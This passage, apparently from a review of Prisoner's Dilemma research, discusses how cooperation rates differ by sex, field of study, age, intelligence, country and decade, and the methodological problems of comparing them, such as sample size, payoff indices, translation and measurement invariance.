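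Experimental economists generally forbid deception, partly because participants who have heard of it may stop believing what they are told. Suspicion can also bias comparisons between groups. Psychology students who have read about fake partners may treat the other player as a machine, while engineering students in the same experiment believe their choices affect a real person's earnings. Researchers can keep most of the advantages of a programmed partner without lying. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, participants knew which strategy their robot partners used, so the researchers could distinguish strategic mistakes from a general tendency to cooperate. The drawback is that cooperation no longer helps another person.

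### In the laboratory or at home

Across Gächter and colleagues' eight games, Mechanical Turk workers playing online cooperated about 12 percentage points more often than students in the Nottingham laboratory. The workers were a different population, and they also played on their own computers, without seeing anyone who might be their partner, so the comparison can't show how much the setting contributed. Randomly assigning people from the same subject pool to play in the laboratory or at home would isolate the effect of the setting.

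Dropout is a bigger problem online, because leaving takes only a click. If 24 percent of participants leave, as happened among the workers who played eight games, and those who stay cooperate 49 percent of the time, the rate for the original group would be 37 percent if everyone who left would have defected and 61 percent if they would all have cooperated. The true figure probably lies well inside that range, but dropout could explain a 12-point difference between an online group and a laboratory group that lost almost nobody. The risk is greatest when people leave after seeing the payoffs or an early result, because those who dislike what they see may also be those who would have chosen differently.

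## Do men and women, students and other groups cooperate at different rates?

Men cooperate more than women in some Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, less in others and about equally often in many. Differences in how long people played and whom they played with explain much of the disagreement among these results.

Rapoport and Chammah published the best-known comparison of men and women in 1965. Pairs of men, pairs of women and mixed pairs played hundreds of rounds, and men paired with men cooperated almost twice as often as women paired with women. *The Motivational Basis of Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Hartman, 1972) looked for the reasons behind men's greater cooperation, by then considered "a consistent finding". *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Colman, Pulford and Krockow, 2018) reported a similar comparison in Britain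 over 300 rounds, in which men again cooperated substantially more than women.

Other repeated games gave different results. In *Sex and Communication Effects in a Mixed-Motive Game*, Gibbs found no difference between 20 male, 20 female and 20 mixed pairs in Britain over 180 rounds. With so few pairs, only a large difference would have been clear. In *Gender Differences in Cooperation* (2013), Spanish high-school students played a repeated game on a network, and girls were more likely to cooperate than boys.

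In a long game between two people, a small difference in behaviour can produce a large difference in the cooperation rate. Suppose that in each round a cooperating pair has a 4 percent chance of switching to mutual defection, and a defecting pair has a 6 percent chance of returning to cooperation. In the long run, the pair will cooperate 60 percent of the time. If the two chances are swapped, the pair will cooperate 40 percent of the time, so a 2-point change in each chance changes the cooperation rate by 20 points.

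Mixed pairs hide differences between men and women. Partners in Rapoport and Chammah's long games ended up cooperating about equally often, so a man and a woman playing each other would finish with nearly the same rate even if they started with different inclinations.

### One choice, one stranger

Players in a one-shot game cannot react to a partner's earlier choices. *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) analysed all 31 one-shot studies that Capraro's research group had run online since 2013, with 7,322 American workers on Mechanical Turk. Each player received between 10 and 50 cents and could give money to a partner, and the experimenters multiplied the amount given. In some studies players could give all or nothing, and in others they could give any amount. Women gave 49.7 percent of the maximum on average and men gave 45.2 percent. The gap was 3.6 percentage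 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 5.7, when Capraro estimated it within each study and combined the estimates.

Because he included every study, the result can't come from publishing only the experiments that found a difference. Everyone in the data had passed four comprehension questions, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. But the stakes were tiny, and the result may not hold for larger sums or for people outside the United States.

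The broadest review, *Sex differences in cooperation* by Daniel Balliet and colleagues (2011), covers many kinds of social dilemma. It combined 272 comparisons from 50 years of research, involving 31,642 people in 18 countries according to the news agency UPI (2011). It measured each gap by d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. When about half of all choices are cooperative, the standard deviation of a single choice is 50 percentage points, so a d of 0.1 is a gap of about 5 points.

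The overall d was −0.05, with negative values meaning that women cooperated more. This is a gap of between 2 and 3 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant. Capraro's gap would be about −0.09 on the same scale, so the two analyses differ by only about 2 percentage points, even though just one of them reports a difference between the sexes.

The average also combined two opposite results. Men playing with men cooperated more than women playing with women (d = 0.16, or about 8 points), but women cooperated more than men when the sexes played together (d = −0.22, or about 11 points). Men also cooperated more than women in repeated games. An earlier conference paper, also called *Sex Differences In Cooperation* (Balliet, Li and Macfarlan, 2010), had predicted the mixed-sex result from a sociocultural theory, but the theory failed to predict the finding that women were slightly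 more cooperative in larger groups.

People may also treat partners differently depending on the partner's sex, in which case the partner's behaviour alone would not explain their choices well. In *Random Strategies and Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, 48 men and 48 women played against a program they believed was a man or a woman. Participants cooperated more with supposedly male partners than with supposedly female ones after a cooperative start, although both followed the same program. They must have wanted different things for the two partners or expected different things from them, but their choices alone can't show which.

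### Does risk explain the gap?

Mengel also linked the sex difference to the payoffs. In her collection of experiments, women cooperated more than men when RISK was low and less when it was high, with no difference on average. In an article for the LSE, she concluded that there is "no universal answer" to which sex is more cooperative.

Capraro's results do not fit this explanation well. If a player starts with 1 unit and the experimenters double whatever she gives, then T is 3, R is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, so RISK, which is (P − S)/P, equals 1. It equals 1 for any other multiplier too, because a player who gives everything to a defector ends with nothing. That is the highest value RISK can take without negative payoffs, so under this explanation women should have cooperated less than men, but they cooperated slightly more.

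Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, used these payoffs in dollars and estimated that women were 24 percentage points more likely to cooperate than men, after adjusting for other differences. Participants met and talked beforehand, so they knew whether they were playing a man or a woman. RISK may still influence the gap, especially if people count a participation fee as part of their earnings, but it evidently doesn't determine which sex cooperates more.

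*Sex Differences Concerning Prosocial Behavior in Social Dilemmas*, a study of 1,903 people from ten countries, found the opposite of Capraro. In every country, men on average transferred more of their money to their partner than women did. Attitudes to risk explained part of the difference, but concern for others did not. In a game like Capraro's, though, giving money away doesn't make a player's earnings more uncertain, because she is equally unsure how much her partner will send however much she gives. A dislike of uncertain earnings therefore shouldn't stop her from giving, though she could still hold back because she dislikes being the only one who gives.

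### How many people does a comparison need?

Small samples would produce conflicting results even if every experimenter used the same game. Suppose that 45 percent of women and 40 percent of men would cooperate. An experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (80 percent power), using a test that wrongly reports a difference only 5 percent of the time when there is none. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

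n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The term in square brackets is 0.4875 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so the experimenter needs about 1,530 women and 1,530 men. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

| True cooperation rates | People needed in each group |
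|---|---|
| 45% and 25% | 85 |
| 45% and 35% | 370 |
| 45% and 40% | 1,530 |
| 45% and 43% | 9,670 |

With 100 men and 100 women, an experimenter would detect a true 5-point difference in cooperation rates only about 11 percent of the time. The observed gap would have to be about 14 points to be statistically significant, so any difference she reported would be nearly three times the true size. Most such experiments would find no significant difference, a few would find a large one, and occasionally one would find a difference in the wrong direction.

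Showing that the gap between men and women depends on the game takes even more people. If an experimenter split 3,500 people, about the number in Mengel's collection, equally by sex and between high-risk and low-risk games, she could reliably detect a change in the gap only if it was about 9 percentage points or more.

These calculations assume that everyone chooses independently, which is reasonable in a one-shot game. In repeated games, people in the same session influence each other. Suppose each session has 20 people, all from one group, and their choices have a correlation of 0.1. The required sample is then 2.9 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.1), which raises 1,530 to about 4,440.

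A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who volunteers. If 40 percent of a student body would cooperate, but cooperators are twice as likely as defectors to volunteer, 57 percent of the volunteers will cooperate. Another university with a similar student body but a different way of recruiting could get 40 percent. Recruiting more participants in the same ways would make both figures more precise, but the gap between them would remain.

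### Economics students

Frank and colleagues found a bigger gap between economics students and others than most studies find between men and women. Their 267 students met in groups of three, got to know each other, and then went to separate rooms to choose a move against each of the other two. The experimenters paid each student a single sum that included a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. Before choosing, some groups could make unenforceable promises to cooperate. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

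| | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 40 | 61 |
| Promises allowed | 71 | 74 |
| No promises | 28 | 53 |
| No promises, first two years of college | 26 | 46 |
| No promises, last two years of college | 30 | 60 |

Some of the overall gap between economics majors and other students arises because a larger share of economics majors are men. After adjusting for sex, year of study and whether promises were possible, Frank and colleagues estimated that economics majors were 17 percentage points less likely to cooperate than other students. Misunderstanding probably explains little of this, since everyone received a long briefing and then answered questions to check that they understood the payoffs.

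When students could make promises, the gap in cooperation between economics majors and other students almost disappeared. This suggests that economics majors are willing to cooperate in some circumstances, perhaps because they trust a partner who has made a promise or because they dislike breaking their own promises.

To separate beliefs from preferences, Frank and colleagues asked other Cornell students what they would do if they were certain of their partner's move. When told to assume the partner would cooperate, 58 percent of 31 students in an advanced economics course said they would defect, compared with 34 percent of students from other subjects. Low expectations of the partner can't explain that difference, because all the students were told to assume the same move. But the answers were hypothetical, and with so few students the margin of error was almost as large as the gap.

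Economics courses may make students less cooperative, or less cooperative people may choose economics. To look for an effect of the courses, Frank and colleagues compared students in the earlier and later years of college, as shown in the last two rows of the table. The cooperation rate was about 13 percentage points higher in the later years among students in other subjects, but only about 4 points higher among economics majors. This difference of about 10 points is weak evidence. Even with 60 students in each of the four groups, more than the experiment could have had, the margin of error would be over 20 points. The earlier and later groups were also made up of different people, so some uncooperative students may have switched into economics during college.

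To better isolate the effect of teaching, one study questioned the same students at the start and end of a semester. The students said how likely they and others would be to return a lost envelope containing $100 or to report a billing error in their favour. Their answers most often became more cynical in an economics class whose lecturer stressed the Prisoner's Dilemma, less often in another economics class, and least often in an astronomy class. This design rules out fixed differences between the classes as an explanation, but it measures what students say about honesty, not what they do in the game.

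Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, accepted that economics students appear less cooperative in games and surveys, but argued that researchers should look instead at how these students behave in real situations. The objection matters because students may treat the experiment as a test of what they have learned. Many of Frank and colleagues' participants came from courses that covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a student whose lecturer has called defection the rational choice may defect to give the right answer.

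Frank and colleagues replied in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* (1996). They conceded that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous, but argued that economics training encourages students to see people as self-interested. People with this view, they argued, expect others to defect, and people who expect defection nearly always defect themselves. Their earlier questionnaire supports the last step well, since 30 of 31 economics students and 36 of 41 others said they would defect if they knew their partner would. The first step is harder to establish, because students who already think people are selfish may find economics more appealing.

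Even students of the same subject can differ a great deal, as economics students at two Stockholm universities did in an experiment by Mollerstrom and colleagues. If researchers compared economics students from one of these universities with a group from elsewhere, they could easily mistake a difference between universities for an effect of economics.

### Age

The same data provide some evidence about age. Frank and colleagues estimated that the chance of cooperating rose by almost 7 percentage points with each year of college, or about 20 points from the first year to the fourth. The increase can't continue at that rate for long, and it may not be due to age alone. Fourth-year students have also spent longer at the university, and those who dropped out are no longer in the sample.

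Age can also distort other comparisons. Frank and colleagues discuss a 1981 experiment in which Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames found that economics graduate students put 20 percent of their money into a shared fund, compared with 49 percent for the other participants, who were high-school students and undergraduates. If people become more cooperative as they get older, the age difference would have raised the economists' contributions, so it can't explain why they gave less. To measure the effect of age itself, a researcher would have to follow the same people for years, because comparing 20-year-olds with 60-year-olds also compares two generations.

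### Prison inmates

In *Prisoners and their dilemma*, Khadjavi and Lange (2013) compared inmates of a women's prison in Germany with female students. The inmates played for coffee and cigarettes and the students for an equivalent amount of cash. When both players chose at the same time, 56 percent of the inmates and 37 percent of the students cooperated, according to the American magazine *Reason*.

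ZME Science, a news site, also reports that both players cooperated in 30 percent of inmate pairs and 13 percent of student pairs. These figures are close to what chance would produce given the individual cooperation rates of 56 percent for inmates and 37 percent for students (0.56² is 0.31 and 0.37² is 0.14), so they add little evidence that inmates work together better.

The sequential version of the game helps explain the difference. Second movers behaved the same in both groups, so the inmates were apparently no more willing than the students to reciprocate cooperation. But 63 percent of the students cooperated as first movers, far more than in the simultaneous game, while the inmates' rate did not rise.

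Expectations could explain this. Both students cooperated in 39 percent of pairs in the sequential game, so about 62 percent of cooperative first moves by students were reciprocated. In the simultaneous game, a student who cooperated had only a 37 percent chance of meeting another cooperator. By moving first, an inmate would have raised the chance of meeting a cooperator only from 56 percent to about 62 percent, because second movers in the two groups behaved alike. If both groups roughly knew these odds, students had a strong reason to cooperate more when they moved first, and inmates had almost none.

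This does not explain why inmates would expect more of each other in the simultaneous game. They lived in the same prison and would go on living there, and coffee and cigarettes may be worth more or less there than the experimenters assumed. The comparison is also only with students, who may themselves be unusual. Clark's (2015) review of games played with offenders describes experiments in Norway that found no difference between prisoners and the general population in how they divided money with a passive recipient.

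### Test scores

In 2008 Garett Jones compared repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments at American universities and found more cooperation where students had higher average scores on admission tests. This doesn't show that individual students with higher scores cooperate more, because universities with high-scoring students may also have richer students or different experimenters. Within each university, the high scorers could even be less cooperative.

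Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the idea by choosing who played together. University students in Britain took the Raven test, a set of visual puzzles, and returned two days later to play. The experimenters put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others, without telling the students why. The payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, with a continuation probability of 0.75, as in the game where Dal Bó and Fréchette's students had cooperated most.

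High and low scorers began with similar cooperation rates. The high scorers' rate then rose to between 80 and 90 percent, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40 percent. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good, which suggests that their attitudes did not differ much.

Proto and colleagues attribute the gap between high and low scorers mainly to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Low scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points immediately, but against a partner playing grim it lost them 23 points in each later round, and on average there would be three more rounds. High scorers were at least as quick as low scorers to punish a defection. The gap also disappeared in a coordination game where nobody could gain by breaking off cooperation.

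High scorers were not generally more cooperative. When the continuation probability was 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one unusual session. When high and low scorers played in the same sessions, cooperation rose over time in both groups. The low scorers' 40 percent cooperation rate was therefore partly a result of playing only with each other, and it doesn't apply to mixed sessions.

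A one-shot game offers no long-term gain to protect, and people who understand the payoffs better may be more likely to defect. The title of *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* states its main result. However, Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues in which people with higher IQ scores sent more money as first movers in a sequential game, and responded more strongly as second movers to the amount they received. People who expect others to reciprocate may have good reason to send more, so understanding the game doesn't necessarily lead to defection.

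Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that cooperation fell when players learned each other's intelligence scores, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less.

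## Can cooperation be compared across countries and decades?

Comparing countries is harder than comparing groups of students at one university, because the participants also differ in language, currency and whom they picture when they hear "another person". Researchers either run the same experiment in many countries or pool existing experiments and adjust for the differences. To compare decades, they have to pool experiments from different periods.

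### One game in 42 countries

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports on 18,411 people in 42 countries who played the same game online in December 2018. Each participant started with ten units of money and could give any number of them to a partner, who received double. If both give everything, each ends up with 20 units, and if both keep everything, each has 10. If one keeps everything while the other gives everything, the first ends up with 30 and the other with nothing. These payoffs give a K of one third.

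Participants made 12 decisions, each with a different partner, and never learned the results. The partner was from their own country in four decisions, from another country in four, and of unknown nationality in four. The researchers published half of the decisions on a website under pseudonyms, and participants knew which half.

The cooperation rate here is the average share of the ten units that people gave, not the share of choices that were cooperative. A country where everyone gives five units has the same rate as one where half the people give ten and half give nothing. The table shows the rates in some of the countries.

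| Country | Cooperation (%) | Average age | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 49 | 30 | 47 |
| United States | 48 | 42 | 60 |
| United Kingdom | 43 | 43 | 56 |
| Pakistan | 41 | 29 | 24 |
| Germany | 40 | 45 | 52 |
| China | 36 | 31 | 53 |
| Japan | 34 | 48 | 52 |
| All 42 countries | 41 | 37 | 53 |

Bolivia had the highest cooperation rate and Japan the lowest. The 16-point gap between them is too large to be due to chance, but most countries are too close together to rank reliably. Half of them fall between 39.9 and 43.8 percent. Most samples had about 390 people, and in a pilot study the standard deviation of a single decision was 3.4 units out of ten. With samples of that size and that much variation, two countries may need to differ by as much as 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the British and German rates could easily be the same.

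The standard deviation of the 42 national rates is under 4 points, compared with about 34 points for single decisions in the pilot. By that rough calculation, country accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in what people give.

Romano and colleagues also looked for national characteristics associated with high cooperation. People gave more in countries with historically less infectious disease, longer exposure to Western churches, more individualistic values and looser social ties. These analyses were exploratory, and the characteristics tend to occur together, so 42 data points are too few to show which of them matters, if any does.

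### Whose partner?

The experiment was mainly about national parochialism, the tendency to cooperate more with people from one's own country. It appeared in all 42 countries and was statistically significant in 39. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly three quarters of a unit out of ten. It was about as strong when decisions were private as when they were public, which counts against the idea that people favour compatriots only to look good.

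A national cooperation rate therefore depends on who participants think their partner is. If one laboratory tells Japanese students they are playing other Japanese students, and another tells Bolivians only that they are playing "another participant", part of any difference between the two rates will come from the description. Leaving out the partner's nationality doesn't fully solve the problem, because some participants will assume the partner is a compatriot and others won't.

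Dorrough and Glöckner (2016), in *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation*, recruited representative population samples in six countries for one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the players knew only each other's nationality. People had strong expectations about how cooperative other nationalities would be, and these stereotypes were much the same across countries. The stereotypes may be wrong even though they are widely shared, but they will still affect how conditional cooperators choose.

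Expectations can create differences between groups even when nobody mentions nationality. *A cross‐national analysis of sex differences in prisoner's dilemma games* (Dorrough and Glöckner, 2019), a later experiment with 2,429 people in 12 countries, found that women cooperated less than men and that women's lower expectations of their anonymous partners could explain the difference. Similarly, people in two countries might be equally willing to cooperate with a cooperator but differ in how many cooperators they expect to meet. If so, comparing only their cooperation rates would make one country look less generous.

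### Equal money, equal words and similar people

The same dollar payment can be a stronger incentive in one country than in another, since $5 may be a few minutes' pay in one and several hours' pay in the other. Romano and colleagues set each unit equal to two and a half minutes of the country's average wage. A unit is worth $1 where people earn $24 an hour and 10 cents where they earn $2.40, and all ten units are worth 25 minutes' pay in both places.

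This equalises the time it takes someone on the average wage to earn the money, but someone on a third of that wage must work three times as long for it. It also doesn't equalise what the money buys. Adjusting for local prices instead would do that, but the working time needed to earn the money would then differ. Either conversion leaves K unchanged, so the choice between them matters only if people respond to the size of the stakes.

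Playing for real money apparently made little difference in this experiment. Most participants played for hypothetical money, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers randomly chose some people to play for real money. The amounts those people gave were not significantly different from what the others gave, and they favoured compatriots to the same extent. This is reassuring for those three countries, but it can't rule out an effect elsewhere.

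Translation is harder to check. In back-translation, a common method, one person translates the instructions, another translates them back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. Romano and colleagues used either this or a committee of translators. Back-translation catches errors of meaning but can miss differences in tone. An accurate word for "partner" may suggest a teammate in one language and a business contact in another. In the Stockholm experiment described earlier, changing the game's name from the Stock Market Game to the Community Game raised cooperation by 19 points, more than the gap between Japan and Bolivia. A slight difference in a translated word would probably have a much smaller effect, but even a small effect could reorder the middle of the ranking.

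The participants differed too. Although the researchers balanced the samples by age, gender and income, only 24 percent of the Pakistani participants were women, and the Japanese participants were on average 19 years older than the Pakistanis. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex, but not for everything that distinguishes people who join an online survey panel. The survey was in English in Kenya and Nigeria, so it could reach only people there who were comfortable reading the language. An online panel is also likely to be less typical of a country where education or internet access is less common.

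Student samples have a similar problem. If 10 percent of young people in one country go to university and 60 percent do in another, a study of students in both countries compares a small elite with a majority. Matching the students by age and subject doesn't make the samples equally representative.

### Pooling what others have done

The Cooperation Databank makes it much easier to pool existing experiments. It contains six decades of social dilemma studies published in English, Chinese and Japanese. Experts have coded each study for 275 variables, such as location, group size and whether participants could talk. Anyone can use its online application to select studies and run a meta-analysis.

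The databank includes public goods games as well as Prisoner's Dilemmas. Researchers can compare the two by calculating K for a public goods game. Suppose four people have ten units each, and every unit in the shared fund pays 0.4 units to each member. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 16, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. A lone free-rider gets 22 and a lone contributor gets 4, so K is (16 − 10)/(22 − 4), or one third, the same as in the 42-country game. People may still behave differently in a group of four than in a pair.

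Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, analysed 1,506 studies from 70 societies. After adjusting for ten study features, they found that cooperation varied very little between societies. Grouping the societies by culture explained none of this variation, and neither did any of the national characteristics they tested, including the rule of law, religion, trust and collectivism. They found the same when they compared 41 American states.

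This result conflicts only partly with that of Romano and colleagues, who found differences between countries and linked them to culture. If the standard deviation between countries is 4 points or less, as in the 42-country experiment, one researcher can reasonably call it detectable and another very small. The two results do disagree on whether cooperation is linked to national characteristics. Spadaro and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes their negative findings harder to dismiss, but their data were also noisier because every laboratory had its own procedure.

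Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, in *Institutions and Cooperation*, used the same databank to study how the rules of a game affect cooperation. Their model included K, group size, communication, payment and many other features, but according to the supplementary information it explained only about an eighth of the variation. The unexplained variation had a standard deviation equivalent to around 16 percentage points. With that much noise, a researcher would need about 160 results from each of two countries to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them. Spadaro and colleagues had an average of 32 per society, which is enough to look for broad patterns across 70 societies but not to tell whether Italians cooperate more than Greeks.

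Some important features are also missing. Jin and colleagues had planned to include whether participants learned the others' choices after each round, which strongly affects how cooperation develops. They dropped it because the people coding the studies disagreed about it too often, and it was left out of the databank for the same reason. Later analyses cannot adjust for it until it is coded reliably.

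*Macro-Level Institutions and Micro-Level Economic Behavior* (2024) pooled experiments differently and reached a more positive conclusion about institutions. It combined data from 1,126 laboratory experiments with measures of institutions in 51 countries between 1996 and 2017. People behaved more prosocially when government was more effective and regulation lighter. The study focused on changes within countries, so permanent differences between them, such as language, are less likely to distort the result. But if a country's laboratories changed their methods or recruited different students while its government was improving, those changes could produce what looks like an effect of better government.

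### How much can a correction for K explain?

Suppose experimenters in country A use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, and find a cooperation rate of 50 percent. Experimenters in country B use 5, 3, 2 and 0 and find a rate of 40 percent. The cooperation index K, (R − P)/(T − S), is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, so the payoffs in B are less favorable to cooperation. Readers can't tell from the two rates alone how much of the 10-point gap comes from the payoffs.

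In the pooled data of Gächter and colleagues, the coefficient for K is 0.31, so a difference of 0.3 in K should produce a gap of about 9 percentage points in cooperation, which would explain nearly all of the observed difference.

*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, a meta-analysis of American experiments by Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), gives a coefficient of 0.44. Its supplementary materials show that its coefficients measure changes in the log-odds of cooperation rather than in the cooperation rate, so multiplying 0.44 by 0.3 gives a change of about 0.13 in log-odds, not 13 percentage points. Gächter and colleagues compare the two coefficients directly, although they are on different scales.

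The odds of cooperation are the share who cooperate divided by the share who don't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In country B the odds are 40/60, or 0.67, and the log-odds are −0.41. Raising K by 0.3 raises the log-odds by 0.44 × 0.3, or 0.13, to −0.27, which is a cooperation rate of 43 percent. The payoffs therefore explain only about 3 points of the gap. Jin and colleagues, who also used log-odds, estimated a coefficient of 0.887, which gives between 6 and 7 points.

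| Source of the estimate | Gap due to payoffs (points) | Gap left over (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gächter and colleagues | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Jin and colleagues | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3.2 | 6.8 |

Country A is either almost exactly as cooperative as country B or noticeably more so, depending on the estimate. Each estimate is also uncertain. Gächter and colleagues' 95 percent confidence interval, for example, runs from about 2 to 16 points.

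The estimates differ partly because they come from different kinds of experiments. Gächter and colleagues used eight one-shot games with the same instructions, while the other two analyses pooled one-shot and repeated games from hundreds of laboratories. The effect of K also depends on other features of the experiment. In Jin and colleagues' model, the coefficient falls from 0.887 to about 0.19 when participants can communicate, so the same difference in K then explains little more than 1 point.

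People may also differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Gächter and colleagues found that a 0.3 rise in K went with a rise in cooperation of about 11 percentage points among students, 9 among online workers who played eight games, and 7 among online workers who played one. These differences could be due to chance, but larger ones might exist between countries. K also treats greed and fear as interchangeable, so it can't show whether greed matters more in one country and fear in another.

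Adjusting for K is still better than comparing 50 percent with 40 percent directly, because it removes at least some of a known bias. But if everyone in country A plays one matrix and everyone in country B plays another, no statistical method can separate the effect of the matrix from the effect of the country without an estimate from another source. Running both matrices in both countries would separate the two effects directly.

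### Did Americans become more cooperative?

The American meta-analysis covers 511 studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 young adult participants, mostly college students. After adjusting for features of the studies, the researchers estimated that cooperation rose from 38 to 46 percent over that period, according to Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*.

Adjustment matters because the experiments also changed over time. Later studies used more public goods games and more often let participants punish or reward each other. They had fewer men, fewer repeated games, less communication and slightly lower values of K. Some of these changes should have raised cooperation and others should have lowered it. Together they seem to have had little effect on the trend, since the estimated yearly rise in log-odds was 0.006 without adjustment and 0.005 with it.

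The timing of the rise is less certain. When Yuan and colleagues fitted a curve that could bend at three dates, cooperation rose between 1968 and 1999 and then levelled off. When they allowed four bends, the change was not statistically significant in any single period. The year of the study alone explained only 2 percent of the variation between results, so the rise is visible only across a large number of experiments.

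A change in who goes to college could also produce a rise in cooperation. Far more Americans attended college in 2017 than in 1956, so the later students represent a broader part of the population. We can't tell from the data whether young Americans changed or whether a different mix of them took part in the studies. Only 34 samples were of people who weren't college students, which is too few to check.

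It is even harder to say why cooperation rose. In their main analysis, Yuan and colleagues found that cooperation increased along with income, inequality, urbanisation and the share of people living alone. But almost anything that rises steadily over 60 years will correlate with anything else that does. Inequality, for example, had a correlation of 0.98 with the calendar year. When the researchers removed the long-term trends and tested whether cooperation was unusually high in years when one of these measures was, they found no significant association. They warn that this test is crude, because it reduces hundreds of results to one number per year and ignores differences between studies. Still, the result leaves little support for any particular social explanation.

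Americans' trust in other people, as measured in surveys, fell over roughly the same period. If most people cooperate only when they expect others to, less trust should have meant less cooperation. One possible explanation is that people who have become warier of others in general may still expect a fellow student in a laboratory to cooperate.

Cooperation seems to have risen in China too. In *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024) pooled 254 studies with 29,249 young adults from 1999 to 2019 and found a larger increase than in the United States over a shorter time. Comparing trends is safer than comparing levels when a difference between the countries' studies is constant. For example, if the Chinese instructions have always made the game sound friendlier than the English ones do, this will distort the comparison of levels but not of trends.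 Comparing trends still assumes that recruitment and procedures didn't change differently in the two countries.

### What would make the numbers comparable?

Comparing cooperation rates between countries requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that people equally inclined to cooperate get the same score on average, whichever country they live in. A friendly translation might violate this by raising one country's rate by a fixed amount, which would distort comparisons with other countries but not measurements of change within that country. Confusion about the rules might make the rate respond too weakly to the payoffs, which would distort measurements of change as well.

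Using several matrices in each country can reveal the second fault. Suppose that people in A and B who understand the game behave identically, but half of the participants in B don't understand it and choose at random. The table shows the cooperation rates in percent.

| | K = 0.20 | K = 0.35 | K = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | 32 | 37 | 42 |
| **Country B** | 41 | 43.5 | 46 |

A researcher who used only the harshest game would conclude that B is more cooperative by 9 points. With all three games, she would find that the gap shrinks to 4 points and that people in B respond only half as strongly to the payoffs. This should make her suspect that people in B misunderstand the payoffs, though they might instead understand them and care less about them.

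Checking participants' understanding in each country could help to distinguish these possibilities. Romano and colleagues asked participants what each player would earn if one gave four units and the other gave three (12 and 15, respectively). Participants had two attempts, and the main results were the same after adjusting for who answered correctly the first time. But one fixed-format question may not be enough, because people can do the arithmetic and still misunderstand the situation. Asking some participants in each country to explain the game in their own words would reveal more, including whom they imagined as their partner.

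If the gap in cooperation between two countries is the same with every matrix, payoffs probably affect cooperation in the same way in both. But the gap could still come from how the instructions were translated. To test this, researchers could randomly assign bilingual participants to read the instructions in one language or the other. If participants cooperate more in one language, the wording is affecting the rate, perhaps by bringing different social norms to mind.

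Researchers also need to ask participants how much cooperation they expect from others. If people in two countries responded to their expectations as the Nottingham students did, a 10-point difference in expected cooperation would by itself produce a gap of about 6 points in cooperation rates. Stated expectations can be rationalisations of participants' own choices, so it is useful to add a sequential game, in which the second mover knows the first mover's choice before deciding.

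No cross-country experiment described here combines all of these checks. Romano and colleagues asked about expectations and tested understanding in 42 countries, but used a single matrix. Gächter and colleagues used eight matrices and asked about expectations, but compared students in Nottingham with online workers instead of comparing countries. About 160 students and 120 workers finished all eight games. The workers cooperated more than the students in every game, by between 2 and 17 points, but each gap has a margin of error of around 12 points, so much of that variation could be due to chance. A cross-country study would need larger samples to measure how the gap between populations varies with the matrix.

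Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In all four countries, people who cooperated more in one economic game also tended to cooperate more in others, which suggests that the games measure something similar in each country. These correlations support using the games to compare people within a country, but they don't show that national averages are comparable. If a friendlier translation led every Norwegian to give one unit more, Norway's average would rise but the correlations would stay the same.

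## Is a person's choice stable, and does it predict behaviour outside the laboratory?

Comparisons between countries use averages over hundreds of people, but researchers also use the game to describe individuals, for instance when they ask whether people who cooperate score higher on intelligence tests. A measure of individuals must be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the same person takes it again. It must also be valid, meaning that it reflects what the researcher wants to study, such as a general willingness to help others at one's own expense. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as shoe size would be if it were used to measure generosity.

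In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the researcher learns only whether each person cooperated or defected. Someone who would cooperate with almost anyone gets the same score as someone who hesitated before cooperating and would have defected an hour later.

### The same people, two and four years later

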